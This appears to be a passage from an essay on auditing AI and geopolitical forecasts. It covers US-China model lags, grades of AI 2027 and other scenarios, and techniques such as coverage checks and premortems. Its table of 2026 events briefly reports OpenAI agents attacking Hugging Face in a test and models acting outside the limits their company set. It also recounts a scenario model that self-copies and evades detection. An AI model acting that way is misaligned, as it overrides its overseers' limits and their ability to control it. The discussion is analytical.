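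Kimi K3 did much worse in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. One task was to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on this task, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

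A forecast that China would have "the best AI model" by summer 2026 could therefore be true for coding and clearly false for cyberattacks. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum cyber ability, whereas Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any such change. The American advantage would be smaller for a criminal using only the publicly available versions.

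### How many months behind?

Analysts usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI as a lag, the time since America's best model was only as good as China's best model is now. Companies release models at intervals, so there's rarely an American model with exactly the same score as the Chinese one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate the lag anyway. Suppose a new Chinese model scores 50, and the best American models scored 46 ten months ago and 54 six months ago. Comparing it with the weaker American model gives a lag of ten months, which is too long, and comparing it with the stronger one gives six, which is too short. Drawing a line through the American scores gives about eight months, and scaling01 prefers this method.

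CAISI combines many tests into one measure of ability. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable in April 2026 as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched models that were two months old.

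CAISI's figure is more credible because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on. But the figure still depends on the choice to use equal weighting, because the gap varies widely between tests. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics test, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 32% against 71% on a cybersecurity test. Someone interested only in mathematics would find almost no gap. CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an independent index shows it holding fairly steady.

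The Stanford researchers based their verdict partly on the top American model's 2.7% lead in March 2026. Such a percentage can mean very little. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is rated 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a lead of 58%. Adding 10,000 to every rating would shrink that lead to 4% without changing CAISI's predictions, which depend only on the differences between ratings. The Stanford figure has the same problem if it comes from ratings of this kind, as the equivalent figure in the previous edition did.

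Comparing Chinese models with American ones is different from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. People often treat the two comparisons as the same because most of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight. But OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

| Source | Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American | General index, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
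| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Five subject areas, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's figures, according to CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | General index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, according to NDTV | Open-weight and closed | Cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's two results do not together show that China has cut its lag from seven months to four. UK AISI did find that the lag for open-weight models had fallen from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025, but only on cyber tasks.

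All of these lags also apply only to released models. If an American company has a much better model that only its staff can use, the real gap is larger.

### Chips, power and customers

Model scores show what each country has already built. Forecasts about the balance of power often depend more on what each country will be able to build and sell, and measures of that also give conflicting results.

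Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at ten times China's, counting the chips each country already has. For new production, CalcSnippets' *Anthropic’s 2028 Scenario Paper Is a Reminder* cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still be rising, but more slowly than Nvidia's, and the figures leave out any chips that China imports or smuggles. The same article says Anthropic believes American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, but Anthropic describes that lead as something America could secure by acting now, so an auditor who relied on the article would mistake a goal for the current lead.

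China has the advantage in electricity. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that in 2024 China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States added 51. These figures cover electricity for every purpose, and OpenAI cited them to argue for more American power plants. The gap matters for AI only if a shortage of power stops a country from running the chips it has. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that chips will remain the tighter limit until at least 2028.

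Downloads and revenue, the obvious measures of AI adoption abroad, give opposite results. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that people download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. But this count leaves out the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are closed models that nobody can download. Revenue, which an expert in the TIME article considers the best measure of AI deployment, includes the subscriptions that American companies sell but misses a business in Kenya that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers. A third measure is the number of agreements with governments. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI is offering governments a rival to OpenAI's own programme for countries. But an announced agreement may lead to very little use.

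A forecast that "China will win the Global South" needs a measure of winning before anyone can grade it. The best measure would be an annual survey, in the same countries, of which models people and businesses use.

### *AI 2027* on China and the Pentagon

The AI Futures Project's February grading of *AI 2027* covered only 2025. The scenario's main claims about states come later, mostly in the section on mid-2026. The table gives their grades, based on the evidence available in early October 2026.

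| Claim for 2026 | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| China's leading company is about six months behind the best American models | Average lag of seven months (Epoch AI); eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | About right for released models |
| Chinese-made chips are about three years behind | A Huawei chip has 60% of the performance of a 2022 Nvidia chip on some tasks | About right, or slightly generous to China |
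| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | At most 9%, if America has ten times as much as China | Probably too high |
| China begins to nationalise AI research, and companies share their methods | DeepSeek and Moonshot released separate open-weight models in April and July | Looks wrong so far |
| China creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant | No confirmation | Unconfirmed |
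| The US Defense Department quietly begins to contract directly with the leading AI company | It announced a contract with OpenAI in June 2025 | Right in substance, but early and public |
| Party members discuss blockading Taiwan | Secret | Cannot tell |

The Huawei figure, reported by DW, comes from DeepSeek's tests of running models. DW adds that Chinese chips fall further short at training them. The computing power figure comes from Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, so it isn't fully independent of the scenario.

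The scenario was most accurate where it predicted little change. When it came out, Chinese models had already been several months behind for two years, so a forecaster who expected the gap to stay the same would have done as well. The scenario's claims about what governments would decide test political judgement better, and they have been less accurate.

The claim about the development zone is the most useful of these because it is specific. In the story, the zone houses a huge data centre and homes for researchers, receives over 80% of China's new AI chips, and has enough power for the largest computing cluster in the world. Satellite images could show whether anyone is building such a place, although the share of chips might remain secret. The auditor should grade the location separately, because if China built the zone next to a different power station, the claim about Tianwan would be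 false, but the important prediction that China would build such a zone would still be correct.

There's some reason to doubt that the zone exists. As mentioned above, the scenario's team has found fault with its account of China in mid-2026. Companies that let anyone download their models also don't seem to be part of a secretive national project. But the scenario allows a year for the best researchers to merge into one group, so that part of the claim can't be proven wrong until mid-2027.

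The slower pace of events also affects the forecast of American dominance. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI doesn't begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s, because China will have had time to develop its own chips. An auditor therefore can't move every event in the scenario a few years later and assume the same country will be ahead.

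### "Situational Awareness"

The two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, mentioned above, grades eight claims: three are on track, one is wrong, two are open, and two are too early to grade. The three on track concern the abilities of AI models, progress in computing power and algorithms, and investment. Of the three claims about the balance of power, one is wrong, one (an American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028) is open, and one (a decisive advantage from superintelligence) is not due until the 2030s.

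The scorecard marks one claim as wrong, namely that open-source AI would fade while secret algorithms gave America a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their algorithms and models like state secrets, which makes sense only if rivals can't soon get something nearly as good. The scorecard found that DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best closed models and much cheaper.

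On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner was right, because the best models are still proprietary. The scorecard rejects this reading because the essays' policy advice depends on the broader claim, and a careful reader in 2024 would have understood the prediction that way. A commenter replied that open models are too far behind to make an arms race less urgent, and that investors clearly believe closed models have an advantage. The scorecard's author conceded that open models could keep up without eliminating America's advantage, but still considered the prediction a clear miss.

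The dispute is easier to settle if the auditor splits the claim into three parts. The first, that the best model is closed, is still true. The second, that open models have faded, is false. The third, that America has a lasting advantage, is unresolved, and open-weight models are only part of the evidence. Qwen 3.7 Max may be irrelevant to the second part, because Epoch AI lists an earlier Max model as closed. If this one is closed too, it is evidence about China's progress, not about open models.

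The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress is steady, a four-month lead gives a country little more than four months of better products. If AI starts improving itself rapidly, as Aschenbrenner expects between 2027 and 2029, the same lead could be decisive. People who agree on the size of the gap can therefore disagree about whether secrecy is worthwhile.

The scorecard gives in advance the conditions that would change its verdict, which few scorecards do. The claim's status would return to "open" if open models lagged by more than about 18 months for two generations in a row. That threshold is very high. If the lag grew from four months to 15, most people would say open models were fading, but the scorecard would still mark the prediction wrong.

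The claim about a government project needs a definition of what counts as one before its deadline. In November 2025 the Trump administration announced the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project. The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* reports that 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have joined. The mission doesn't meet the claim as the scorecard states it, because its purpose is to use AI to speed up work on science, energy and national security, not to build AGI. A generous grader might still count it as the project Aschenbrenner predicted.

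### OpenAI's four scenarios

OpenAI's newsletter *The Prompt* (2025) lists four possible futures for AI, some led by the United States and some by China. Sam Brannen of OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations team signed the analysis, and an anonymous blog post, *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, reproduces it with a commentary from a Chinese perspective. The scenarios cover two years and should end around the start of 2028, since OpenAI lists them just before an item on the first anniversary of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

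OpenAI gives no probabilities for its scenarios, which it builds from two drivers, computing capacity and AI adoption. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* describes a chart by OpenAI with America's relative computing capacity on one axis and American adoption on the other.

| | American adoption high | American adoption low |
|---|---|---|
| **American computing capacity high** | America's AI Century | China's AI+ World |
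| **American computing capacity low** | The US Standard | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics |

OpenAI suggests watching three things to tell which future is unfolding: China's progress on computing, each side's market share in different countries and regions, and adoption within the United States and China. These are sensible choices, but OpenAI doesn't say how to measure them or what level counts as "high".

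The choice of boundary for computing could decide the result in advance. "Low" might mean that America has no more computing power than China. If America now has ten times as much and doubles it every year, China would have to increase its own more than sixfold every year to catch up in two years, so two of the four futures would be almost impossible. If "low" only means that America's lead is shrinking, either of those futures could happen within months.

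Adoption has the opposite problem, because current evidence already supports both scenarios. The world looks like "America's AI Century" if adoption is measured by revenue, and like "China's AI+ World" if it is measured by downloads from Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore claim in 2028 that almost any outcome matched one of its scenarios.

The three signs to watch also don't measure the gap between American and Chinese models, even though "America's AI Century" includes a commanding American lead in model performance and "The US Standard" has Chinese models lagging behind. The United States could lead in computing power and sales while Chinese models were just as good, but no scenario describes that combination.

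The anonymous blogger's commentary shows how easily a likely future can fail to match any one of the four scenarios. The blogger gives them probabilities of 25%, 20%, 15% and 40%, which add up to 100%, but describes the most probable outcome as a divided world, in which America dominates frontier research and Western markets while China dominates emerging markets and AI built into devices. That outcome has elements of at least two of the scenarios, so the percentages can't be graded as they stand.

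OpenAI could make its chart gradable by choosing one measure and one threshold for each axis. For example, computing capacity could count as high if America has at least five times as much as China at the end of 2027, and adoption could count as high if American companies supply more than half of the AI that businesses use in 20 named countries. Readers might object to those choices, but they would know in 2028 which of the four futures had occurred.

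## Finding what a forecast left out

The gap in OpenAI's four scenarios is easy to spot because they have only two drivers. In most forecasts, the auditor has to search for what is missing and then work out why the forecaster left it out.

### Why something is missing

Some omissions are blind spots, factors that turned out to matter but that the forecaster never considered. The Washington Times (2012) gives an example from Global Trends, a series of long-range reports by the US National Intelligence Council. An early report discussed terrorism against American military and diplomatic facilities abroad, but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of an attack on American soil. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had criticised the series, told the newspaper that analysts knew the threat from non-state groups was growing, but lacked the imagination to see that something like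 9/11 could happen.

Other forecasters consider an event but wrongly judge it unlikely, as superforecasters did with AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters can also decide that a factor won't matter. In *AI 2027*, open-source models stay a year or two behind the leading companies. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats these models as largely irrelevant to the story because the explosive phase of progress lasts only a year or two. Critics can dispute that reasoning, but the forecast didn't overlook open-source AI.

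Authors also leave things out to keep a forecast readable. Fyffe warns in *Hypothetical futures and the polycrisis* that with too many drivers, the number of possible futures "may expand to the point of uselessness". CFG dropped some futures with open-weight models partly for this reason.

Some institutions aren't allowed to discuss certain subjects. The US National Intelligence Council asked the think tank RAND to critique a draft of the 2025 edition of *Global Trends*. RAND then wrote a separate paper on what the trends meant for American policy, which the council could not address because it is an intelligence organisation. Governments may also keep their best work on the future private and use public reports such as *Global Trends* mainly to communicate, according to GPPi's *Foresight Myths, Debunked* (2025). An auditor with only the public version can list what is missing, but can't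 tell whether the institution overlooked it or left it out deliberately.

If a forecast left out an event, drafts, supplements and interviews from before the event can show whether the authors discussed it. If none of them mention it, the auditor should record the reason for the omission as unknown, because people don't write down every possibility they reject.

### Why accuracy scores don't reveal blind spots

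Accuracy scores cover only the questions that were asked, so a forecaster can score better by never thinking about an event than by considering and dismissing it. Suppose a forecaster answers 40 questions with an average Brier score of 0.12, and none of them covers the most important event of the year. The score stays at 0.12. If someone had asked about the event and the forecaster had given it a 1% chance, that answer would have scored 0.98 and raised the average to 0.141.

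A forecast can also come true because of something its author never considered. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* quotes Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the council's 1997 prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. The American invasion of 2003 made the prediction true, and a grader would mark it correct whether or not the council's analysts had considered an invasion.

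When an omitted factor makes other forecasts wrong, their scores can give an indirect clue to the omission, but the auditor still has to find the cause. Townhall (2012) says that the 1997 report assumed continuing world economic growth without stating or examining the assumption, and that the 2008 crisis made almost every prediction in the report wrong. "Almost every" may be too strong, but one unexamined assumption can clearly cause many errors.

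The same limit applies to reviews that go through a forecaster's own list. GZERO Media's *Top Risks of 2025 reviewed* grades the risks that the consultancy Eurasia Group named for that year. It concludes that Eurasia Group overestimated how much Donald Trump's policies would hurt the economy, which was benefiting from a surge of investment in AI. The review mentions AI investment because it made a forecast on the list wrong, and would not have covered a development that affected none of the listed risks.

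### The review of Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council published its first Global Trends report in 1997, and the reports look about 15 to 20 years ahead. Before writing the fifth, *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the council commissioned an academic study of the previous four to find "persistent blind spots and biases" as well as strengths, then held a conference on how to fix the shortcomings. The table compares the six findings, which the council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* also lists, with what appears in *Global Trends 2030*.

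| Finding about the earlier reports | In the 2030 edition |
|---|---|
| They assumed that America would remain central and said too little about how others would respond if it declined or reasserted itself | A chapter on possible paths for America's role |
| They described the rise of non-state actors without making clear how their role compared with that of states | A major trend called "diffusion of power" and a scenario called "Nonstate World" |
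| They got the direction of change right but tended to underestimate its speed, especially for China | A prediction that change will accelerate |
| They paid too little attention to crises and sudden breaks | Six "game-changers" posed as open questions, and a list of disruptive "black swans" |
| They neglected ideology, including small shifts in attitudes that affect behaviour | Not among the four major trends or six game-changers |
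| They needed more on the indirect consequences of events | Interactive material for exploring scenario simulations |

The council also gave disruptive technologies a separate section and put more emphasis on alternative scenarios. It left readers to judge whether it had met the reviewers' challenges.

The clearest change concerned America's role. The reviewers thought American power could either decline or decisively return, and the council made the question one of its game-changers. Overseas readers had also complained about how earlier editions treated America's role.

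The council's response on speed is harder to assess. *Reflections on Global Trends 2030* (2014) quotes the new edition's statement that "the rate of change will accelerate in the future". That statement corrects a tendency to underestimate change only if the forecasters also adjust their figures and dates. The new edition forecasts that China's economy will probably overtake America's a few years before 2030. If the council brought that date forward because earlier reports had underestimated China, it may have overcorrected.

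Ideology was the hardest problem to turn into a forecast. The reviewers called it "a frustratingly fuzzy concept" that is difficult to define or measure. An auditor should still report this kind of omission, but can't expect the next edition to fix it by adding a number.

Outsiders could not check how the reviewers had reached their conclusions. According to the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, the full study was not available when the new edition came out. Readers had the council's own summary of the criticism, so they couldn't tell whether the summary had left anything out.

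An auditor without access to such a study can still find an unexamined assumption by comparing successive editions of a forecast. In the CSBA's *American Götterdämerung Is a Perennial Pundit’s Game*, Edelman, who had written a rival assessment, points out that the council expected American primacy to continue in its 2004 report but made a drastically different forecast in 2008. He asks what had changed so much in four years. Forecasters who can't answer such a question probably hadn't worked out what their earlier conclusion depended on.

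*Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), by James Wirtz and former CIA political analyst Roger George, examines the 2008 report *Global Trends 2025*. Wirtz and George attribute weaknesses in the report to several analytical biases, and say it gave too little weight to a critical factor that American estimates of the future generally neglect. An omission shared by many reports is more likely to come from how the institution works than from one team's lapse, so replacing the team may not fix it. Wirtz and George also complain that intelligence scholars have spent relatively little time studying why important developments go entirely unnoticed.

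In 1983, the CIA's director set up a panel to study judgments made before major surprises, and it found a similar problem in shorter-term estimates. Bobby W., writing as a CIA analyst in *The Limits of Prediction* (2019), reports that the panel blamed the most significant errors on forecasts of a single outcome, based on the prevailing wisdom, which produced a "prejudice toward continuity".

That finding needs caution because the panel chose cases in which something had changed dramatically, so forecasters who expected continuity were bound to look bad. Bobby W. notes that analysts who extrapolate from the present are often right, so a fair test would also include predictions of dramatic changes that didn't happen. The academic study of Global Trends covered whole reports, which makes its similar criticism stronger.

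### The coverage check

A coverage check starts from what happened and works back to the forecast. It has four steps:

1. The auditor fixes the period, the sources and the number of events to list.
2. Someone who has not read the forecast lists the most important events in those sources.
3. A second person looks for each event in the forecast and marks it as foreseen, mentioned or absent, quoting the passage that supports the mark.
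4. The auditor looks for evidence of why the absent events are missing.

An event counts as foreseen if the forecast has it, or something very similar, happening in the period. It counts as mentioned if the forecast includes the factor behind it but no such event, or gives the event only a minor role. The marker should also record events that the forecast places outside the period, since getting a date wrong is different from overlooking an event.

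#### Ten events of 2026

The table applies these marks to *AI 2027*'s chapters for 2026, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with a co-author's permission. The events run up to early October, and the sources include the Associated Press and a study of young workers by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Whoever compiled the list knew the scenario, so the list isn't blind. The example shows how the marking works, and nobody should quote its totals as a measure of the scenario's coverage.

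| Event | Source | Mark for the 2026 chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Anthropic, June | Foreseen: AI automates much of coding |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue passes $65 billion | Reuters, August | Foreseen, in the figures published with the story |
| Employment of people aged 22–25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August | Foreseen: turmoil for junior software engineers |
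| Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, tops a coding leaderboard | NDTV | Mentioned: an open-weight model matches an older leading one |
| About 700 OpenAI agents attack the AI company Hugging Face during a test | METR, August | Absent; a similar ability appears in January 2027 |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Associated Press, September | Absent |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns | Reuters, September | Absent; a company withholds a model in January 2027 |
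| Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary safety accord | Associated Press, September | Absent; the government adds security requirements in February 2027 |
| The United States and China agree to hold talks on AI | Reuters, September | Absent |
| OpenAI publishes 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model | OpenAI, October | Absent |

Six of the ten events are absent from the 2026 chapters. If the marker also counts the chapters for January and February 2027, the shelved release moves to "foreseen", the Hugging Face attack and the safety accord move to "mentioned", and only three events are absent. In the January 2027 chapter, the fictional company OpenBrain finds that its new model could hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection, and keeps the model from the public. AI 2027 therefore covers these dangers but dates them slightly later.

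The government's role is also partly a matter of timing. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the scenario, American officials start paying attention to AI in early 2027 and draw the companies into a relationship like that of defence contractors. The real accord came earlier and was voluntary. A strict marker could still call the accord absent from the scenario, because a contract with security requirements is quite different from a promise to accept outside auditors.

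Three of the six omissions are related. The attack, the pause and the shelved release all involve OpenAI models that acted outside the limits the company had set, so one missing idea could explain all three.

The three remaining omissions may not be blind spots either. The team's failed attempt to write a slowdown ending shows that they had considered pauses and international cooperation, at least in general terms, and judged them unlikely. The mathematics results could be missing because the story concentrates on AI research. Without notes from 2025, an auditor can't tell whether the team foresaw such results and skipped them.

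The choice of sources can also change the result. Someone compiling the list from European legal news would probably have included the EU's decision, in force since July, to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. The scenario's chapters for 2026 contain nothing about European law. The scenario would have done much better against a list of product launches.

#### Checking in the other direction

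A report can score well on coverage by naming hundreds of possibilities, but its readers won't know which ones to prepare for. The Stimson Center credits the Global Trends series with predicting developments from the rise of populism to the COVID-19 pandemic, and notes that the reports expanded over the years to cover more regions and subjects. Some of that success may be due to the expansion.

The auditor should therefore also list the forecast's main events and check how many happened. *AI 2027*'s final chapter for 2026 includes a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington and a 30% rise in the stock market over the year. The auditor can't grade the market claim until the year ends. Reporting both lists shows whether an author covered so much by predicting too many things.

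### Judging importance in hindsight

The weakest part of a coverage check is deciding which events were important. The auditor knows what happened next, so an incident that led to new laws looks more important than an equally dangerous one that people forgot. If the Hugging Face attack leads to strict controls on AI agents, later auditors will treat it as a turning point that any good forecaster should have included, but they may leave it off the list if little follows.

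Lists of events also favour surprises. Newspapers report a pause in training, but rarely report that a company trained its models as usual. A forecaster who correctly expected no war over Taiwan would get no credit if the auditor checked the forecast only against a list of headlines. The auditor can reduce this problem by asking the person compiling the list to include a few important things that stayed the same, chosen from what people were debating when the forecast came out.

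Sources written during the period are better than histories written later, because they show what people thought important at the time. But journalists can overlook developments whose effects take years to appear, so a sensible audit would check for omissions at the end of the period and again five years later, and publish both lists. Events that appear on both are the most reliable evidence of a serious omission.

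Having two people each list the events shows how much the result depends on one person's judgement. If each lists ten events and only four appear on both lists, a coverage score based on either list means very little. The auditor could then grade the shared events separately or ask for a longer list.

### Looking for omissions beforehand

Auditors can avoid hindsight by examining a forecast before its events happen. For example, in a key-assumptions check, the forecasters list everything that must be true for their forecast to work and ask what would happen if each item were false. *Evidence, Visualization, and Biases* (Walker, 2025) gives students similar questions for examining British government scenarios, including whether the assumptions behind a path are stated and whether any alternatives were overlooked.

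*AI 2027* explains that its forecast through 2026 is based largely on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For those trends to continue, companies have to keep training larger models. Someone checking that assumption in 2025 could have asked what might make a company stop, which would have led to the possibility of a safety pause. This is easy to say after a pause has happened. The same exercise would also have produced many possibilities that never came about, such as a long power shortage, and the authors would still have had to decide which to include.

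The hardest assumptions to find are those that everyone in a forecasting group shares, but comparing different groups' work can expose them. In one path in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, private investors lose enthusiasm and stop funding huge training facilities. *AI 2027* has no such event in its chapters for 2026, so a reader could have seen in advance that its story depended on continued funding. The comparison was useful for showing this, even though funding has held up so far.

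Analysts at the Council of the EU supplement their own general outlook for 2026 with 35 others, from publishers including The Economist and Nature, because no single exercise can cover everything. But these outlooks may all miss the same things if their authors read the same news and each other's reports.

A premortem asks forecasters to imagine that their forecast has failed and to explain why. If they expect AI to automate coding by 2028, they might imagine that it is 2029 and programmers still do most of the coding. Bobby W. recommends a similar "what if" analysis for intelligence officers. The officers assume that a particular future has come about, work backwards to the conditions that made it possible, and list signs that it is approaching. They and the officials they advise should then revisit the list periodically.

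A red team is a group whose job is to attack the forecast. The council did a mild version of this when it asked RAND to critique a draft that the council could still change. For the seventh edition, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) talked with outsiders, from high school students to academics, to help identify its "biases and blind spots".

If two red teams work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much they have missed. Suppose each team finds eight important omissions and four are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's omissions, so it probably found about half of all of them, which implies a total of 16:

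estimated total = first team's findings × second team's findings ÷ shared findings

The two teams have found 12 omissions between them, which leaves about four to find. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all omissions are equally easy to find. Real teams tend to notice the same obvious gaps, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Another method is to let people who disagree with the forecast write some of the questions. An optimist about AI might ask when a model will reach a certain benchmark score, while a sceptic might ask whether companies will still be paying for the model a year later. A critic worried about safety could have asked in 2025 whether a leading company would pause training for at least a week by the end of 2026. Horowitz and Tetlock want the Global Trends reports to assign "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities"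 to possible futures. Once a forecaster has given a probability for the critic's question, the forecast no longer omits that event, and auditors can grade the answer with an ordinary scoring rule.

#### Do these techniques work?

Psychologists have tested parts of the premortem. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in *Back to the Future* (1989) that people gave fuller explanations of an event when told that it had definitely happened than when its outcome was uncertain. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered less. This supports telling forecasters that their forecast has failed rather than that it might fail, although fuller explanations aren't necessarily more accurate.

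In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing the plan's disadvantages. That is useful if people start out overconfident, but the experiment did not test whether they had found the problems that would have occurred. Klein invented the premortem, so independent tests would be more convincing.

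Evidence for key-assumptions checks and red teams is weaker, and much of it is practitioners' experience. Researchers could test a technique directly by randomly assigning teams to write forecasts with or without it, then running a blind coverage check on all the forecasts after the forecast period ends. If the technique raised the share of important events that forecasts covered from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 385 independent events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At ten events per forecast, that is about 39 forecasts per group, and more if every forecast is checked against the same events.

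Researchers can run a quicker test by giving old forecasts to new teams, withholding the outcomes, and asking what the forecasts left out. The teams would have to know little about the period, or they would remember what happened. Forecasts about obscure industries or small countries would therefore suit this test better than *AI 2027*, although success with them wouldn't prove that the technique works for AI.

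## What critics from other regions add

Forecasters who live in one country and read the same news tend to overlook the same things, so people from elsewhere are an obvious choice for a red team. They may know local facts or make different assumptions about how states behave, and either can make a forecast more accurate. They may also care about different outcomes, though that can't improve a forecast's accuracy.

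Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that Chinese AI companies define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". Forecasters should therefore give a higher probability that a Chinese company will announce AGI by 2028 than they would under a stricter definition. The report also says that the Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek. This makes the grade above for *AI 2027*'s claim about nationalisation ("looks wrong so far") less certain, although DeepSeek and its rivals still release separate models.

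A forecast's assumptions about states can matter more than its facts. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many American policymakers came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng argues that his country isn't running that race and prefers specialised systems with practical returns to speculative attempts at AGI. If he is right, a forecast that assumes Beijing will answer every American breakthrough by racing towards superintelligence will be wrong, even if its figures on chips are accurate.

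Critics from other regions may also have different values. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a survey in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents, but less than 45% of Americans, thought AI more beneficial than harmful. Part of that gap may be a disagreement about facts, such as how many jobs AI will destroy. The rest is about what people want, which doesn't help forecasters predict when AI will pass a test but can lead them to ask questions they had omitted.

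### The argument from uncorrelated errors

Suppose that each forecaster's error on a question averages zero and has a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.6 because they share sources and assumptions. The average of n forecasts then has this error variance:

0.6 + 0.4 ÷ n

For 100 forecasters, that is 0.604. Adding another 100 people like them would reduce it only to 0.602, and adding even more could never bring it below 0.6.

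Now suppose that 100 forecasters from another region are just as accurate and just as similar to one another, but that their errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of the first group. Averaging the two groups' forecasts gives:

(0.604 + 0.604 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.402

The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls from 0.78 to 0.63, or by about 18%.

Even five outsiders could provide most of this gain. Their average has a variance of 0.68, and giving it half the weight lowers the variance of the combined average to 0.421. But if all 105 people count equally, the variance falls only to about 0.57, so a panel that adds a few outsiders and takes a simple average gains little from them.

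The gain disappears if errors are as closely correlated between the two regions as within each. With a correlation of 0.6 throughout, the result is 0.602, the same as adding 100 more people from the first region. The gain also disappears if the second group is much less accurate. If the covariance between the two groups' averages stays at 0.2, weighting them equally is worse than using the first group alone once the variance of the second group's average exceeds about 1.41, more than twice that of the first. Giving the second group a smaller weight could still help.

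Bias can also cancel the gain. If the first group is unbiased and the second is consistently wrong by 0.9 in one direction, the combined forecast is about as inaccurate as the first group's alone. If both groups have the same bias, averaging doesn't reduce it.

The correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 are invented. An auditor could estimate real ones from past errors, but there don't appear to be any published estimates for regional groups of AI forecasters. Living in different countries also doesn't guarantee that two forecasters' errors are independent, because both may have taken their dates from *AI 2027*.

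### Foreign readers of Global Trends

The Global Trends reports show how hard it is to tell what foreign critics changed. The overseas readers and academic reviewers mentioned above both wanted more about America's role, so neither group can be given sole credit for the chapter on it that the 2012 edition added. The chapter widened the range of outcomes, but the National Intelligence Council gave no probabilities for them. It wrote only that America would "most likely" remain "first among equals" in 2030.

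The council also discussed a draft of that edition with experts in nearly 20 countries and printed a summary of their reactions. Many found the draft too optimistic about technology and individual empowerment, and thought it neglected identity politics. Brazilian participants warned that a growing middle class could damage the environment. Some experts in the United Arab Emirates doubted that the Arab uprisings would lead to democracy, even in the long term.

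Despite those doubts, the published report cited the uprisings as support for the idea that democracy would advance, though it expected many countries to alternate between progress and setbacks. Events have since supported the doubts. The army overthrew Egypt's elected president in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021.

Local experts can also be too cautious about their own country. The Chinese participants said China would need decades to catch up with America and would not be its "peer competitor" in 2030. The 2030 forecast can't be checked yet, but in AI, at least, the two countries' released models are now months apart.

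The summary of reactions doesn't show which passages the council changed. The final report has a section called "A more conflicted ideological landscape", which could be a response to the complaint about identity politics or could have been in the draft already.

Later consultations were larger. In *Global Trends*, an article about the series, former council chairman Treverton (2021) explains that secret information is of little use for looking more than about a year ahead, so the staff have to talk to people. For the 2017 edition, they reached more than 2,000 people and visited more than 30 countries, holding focus groups with students in Mexico City and entrepreneurs in Bangalore.

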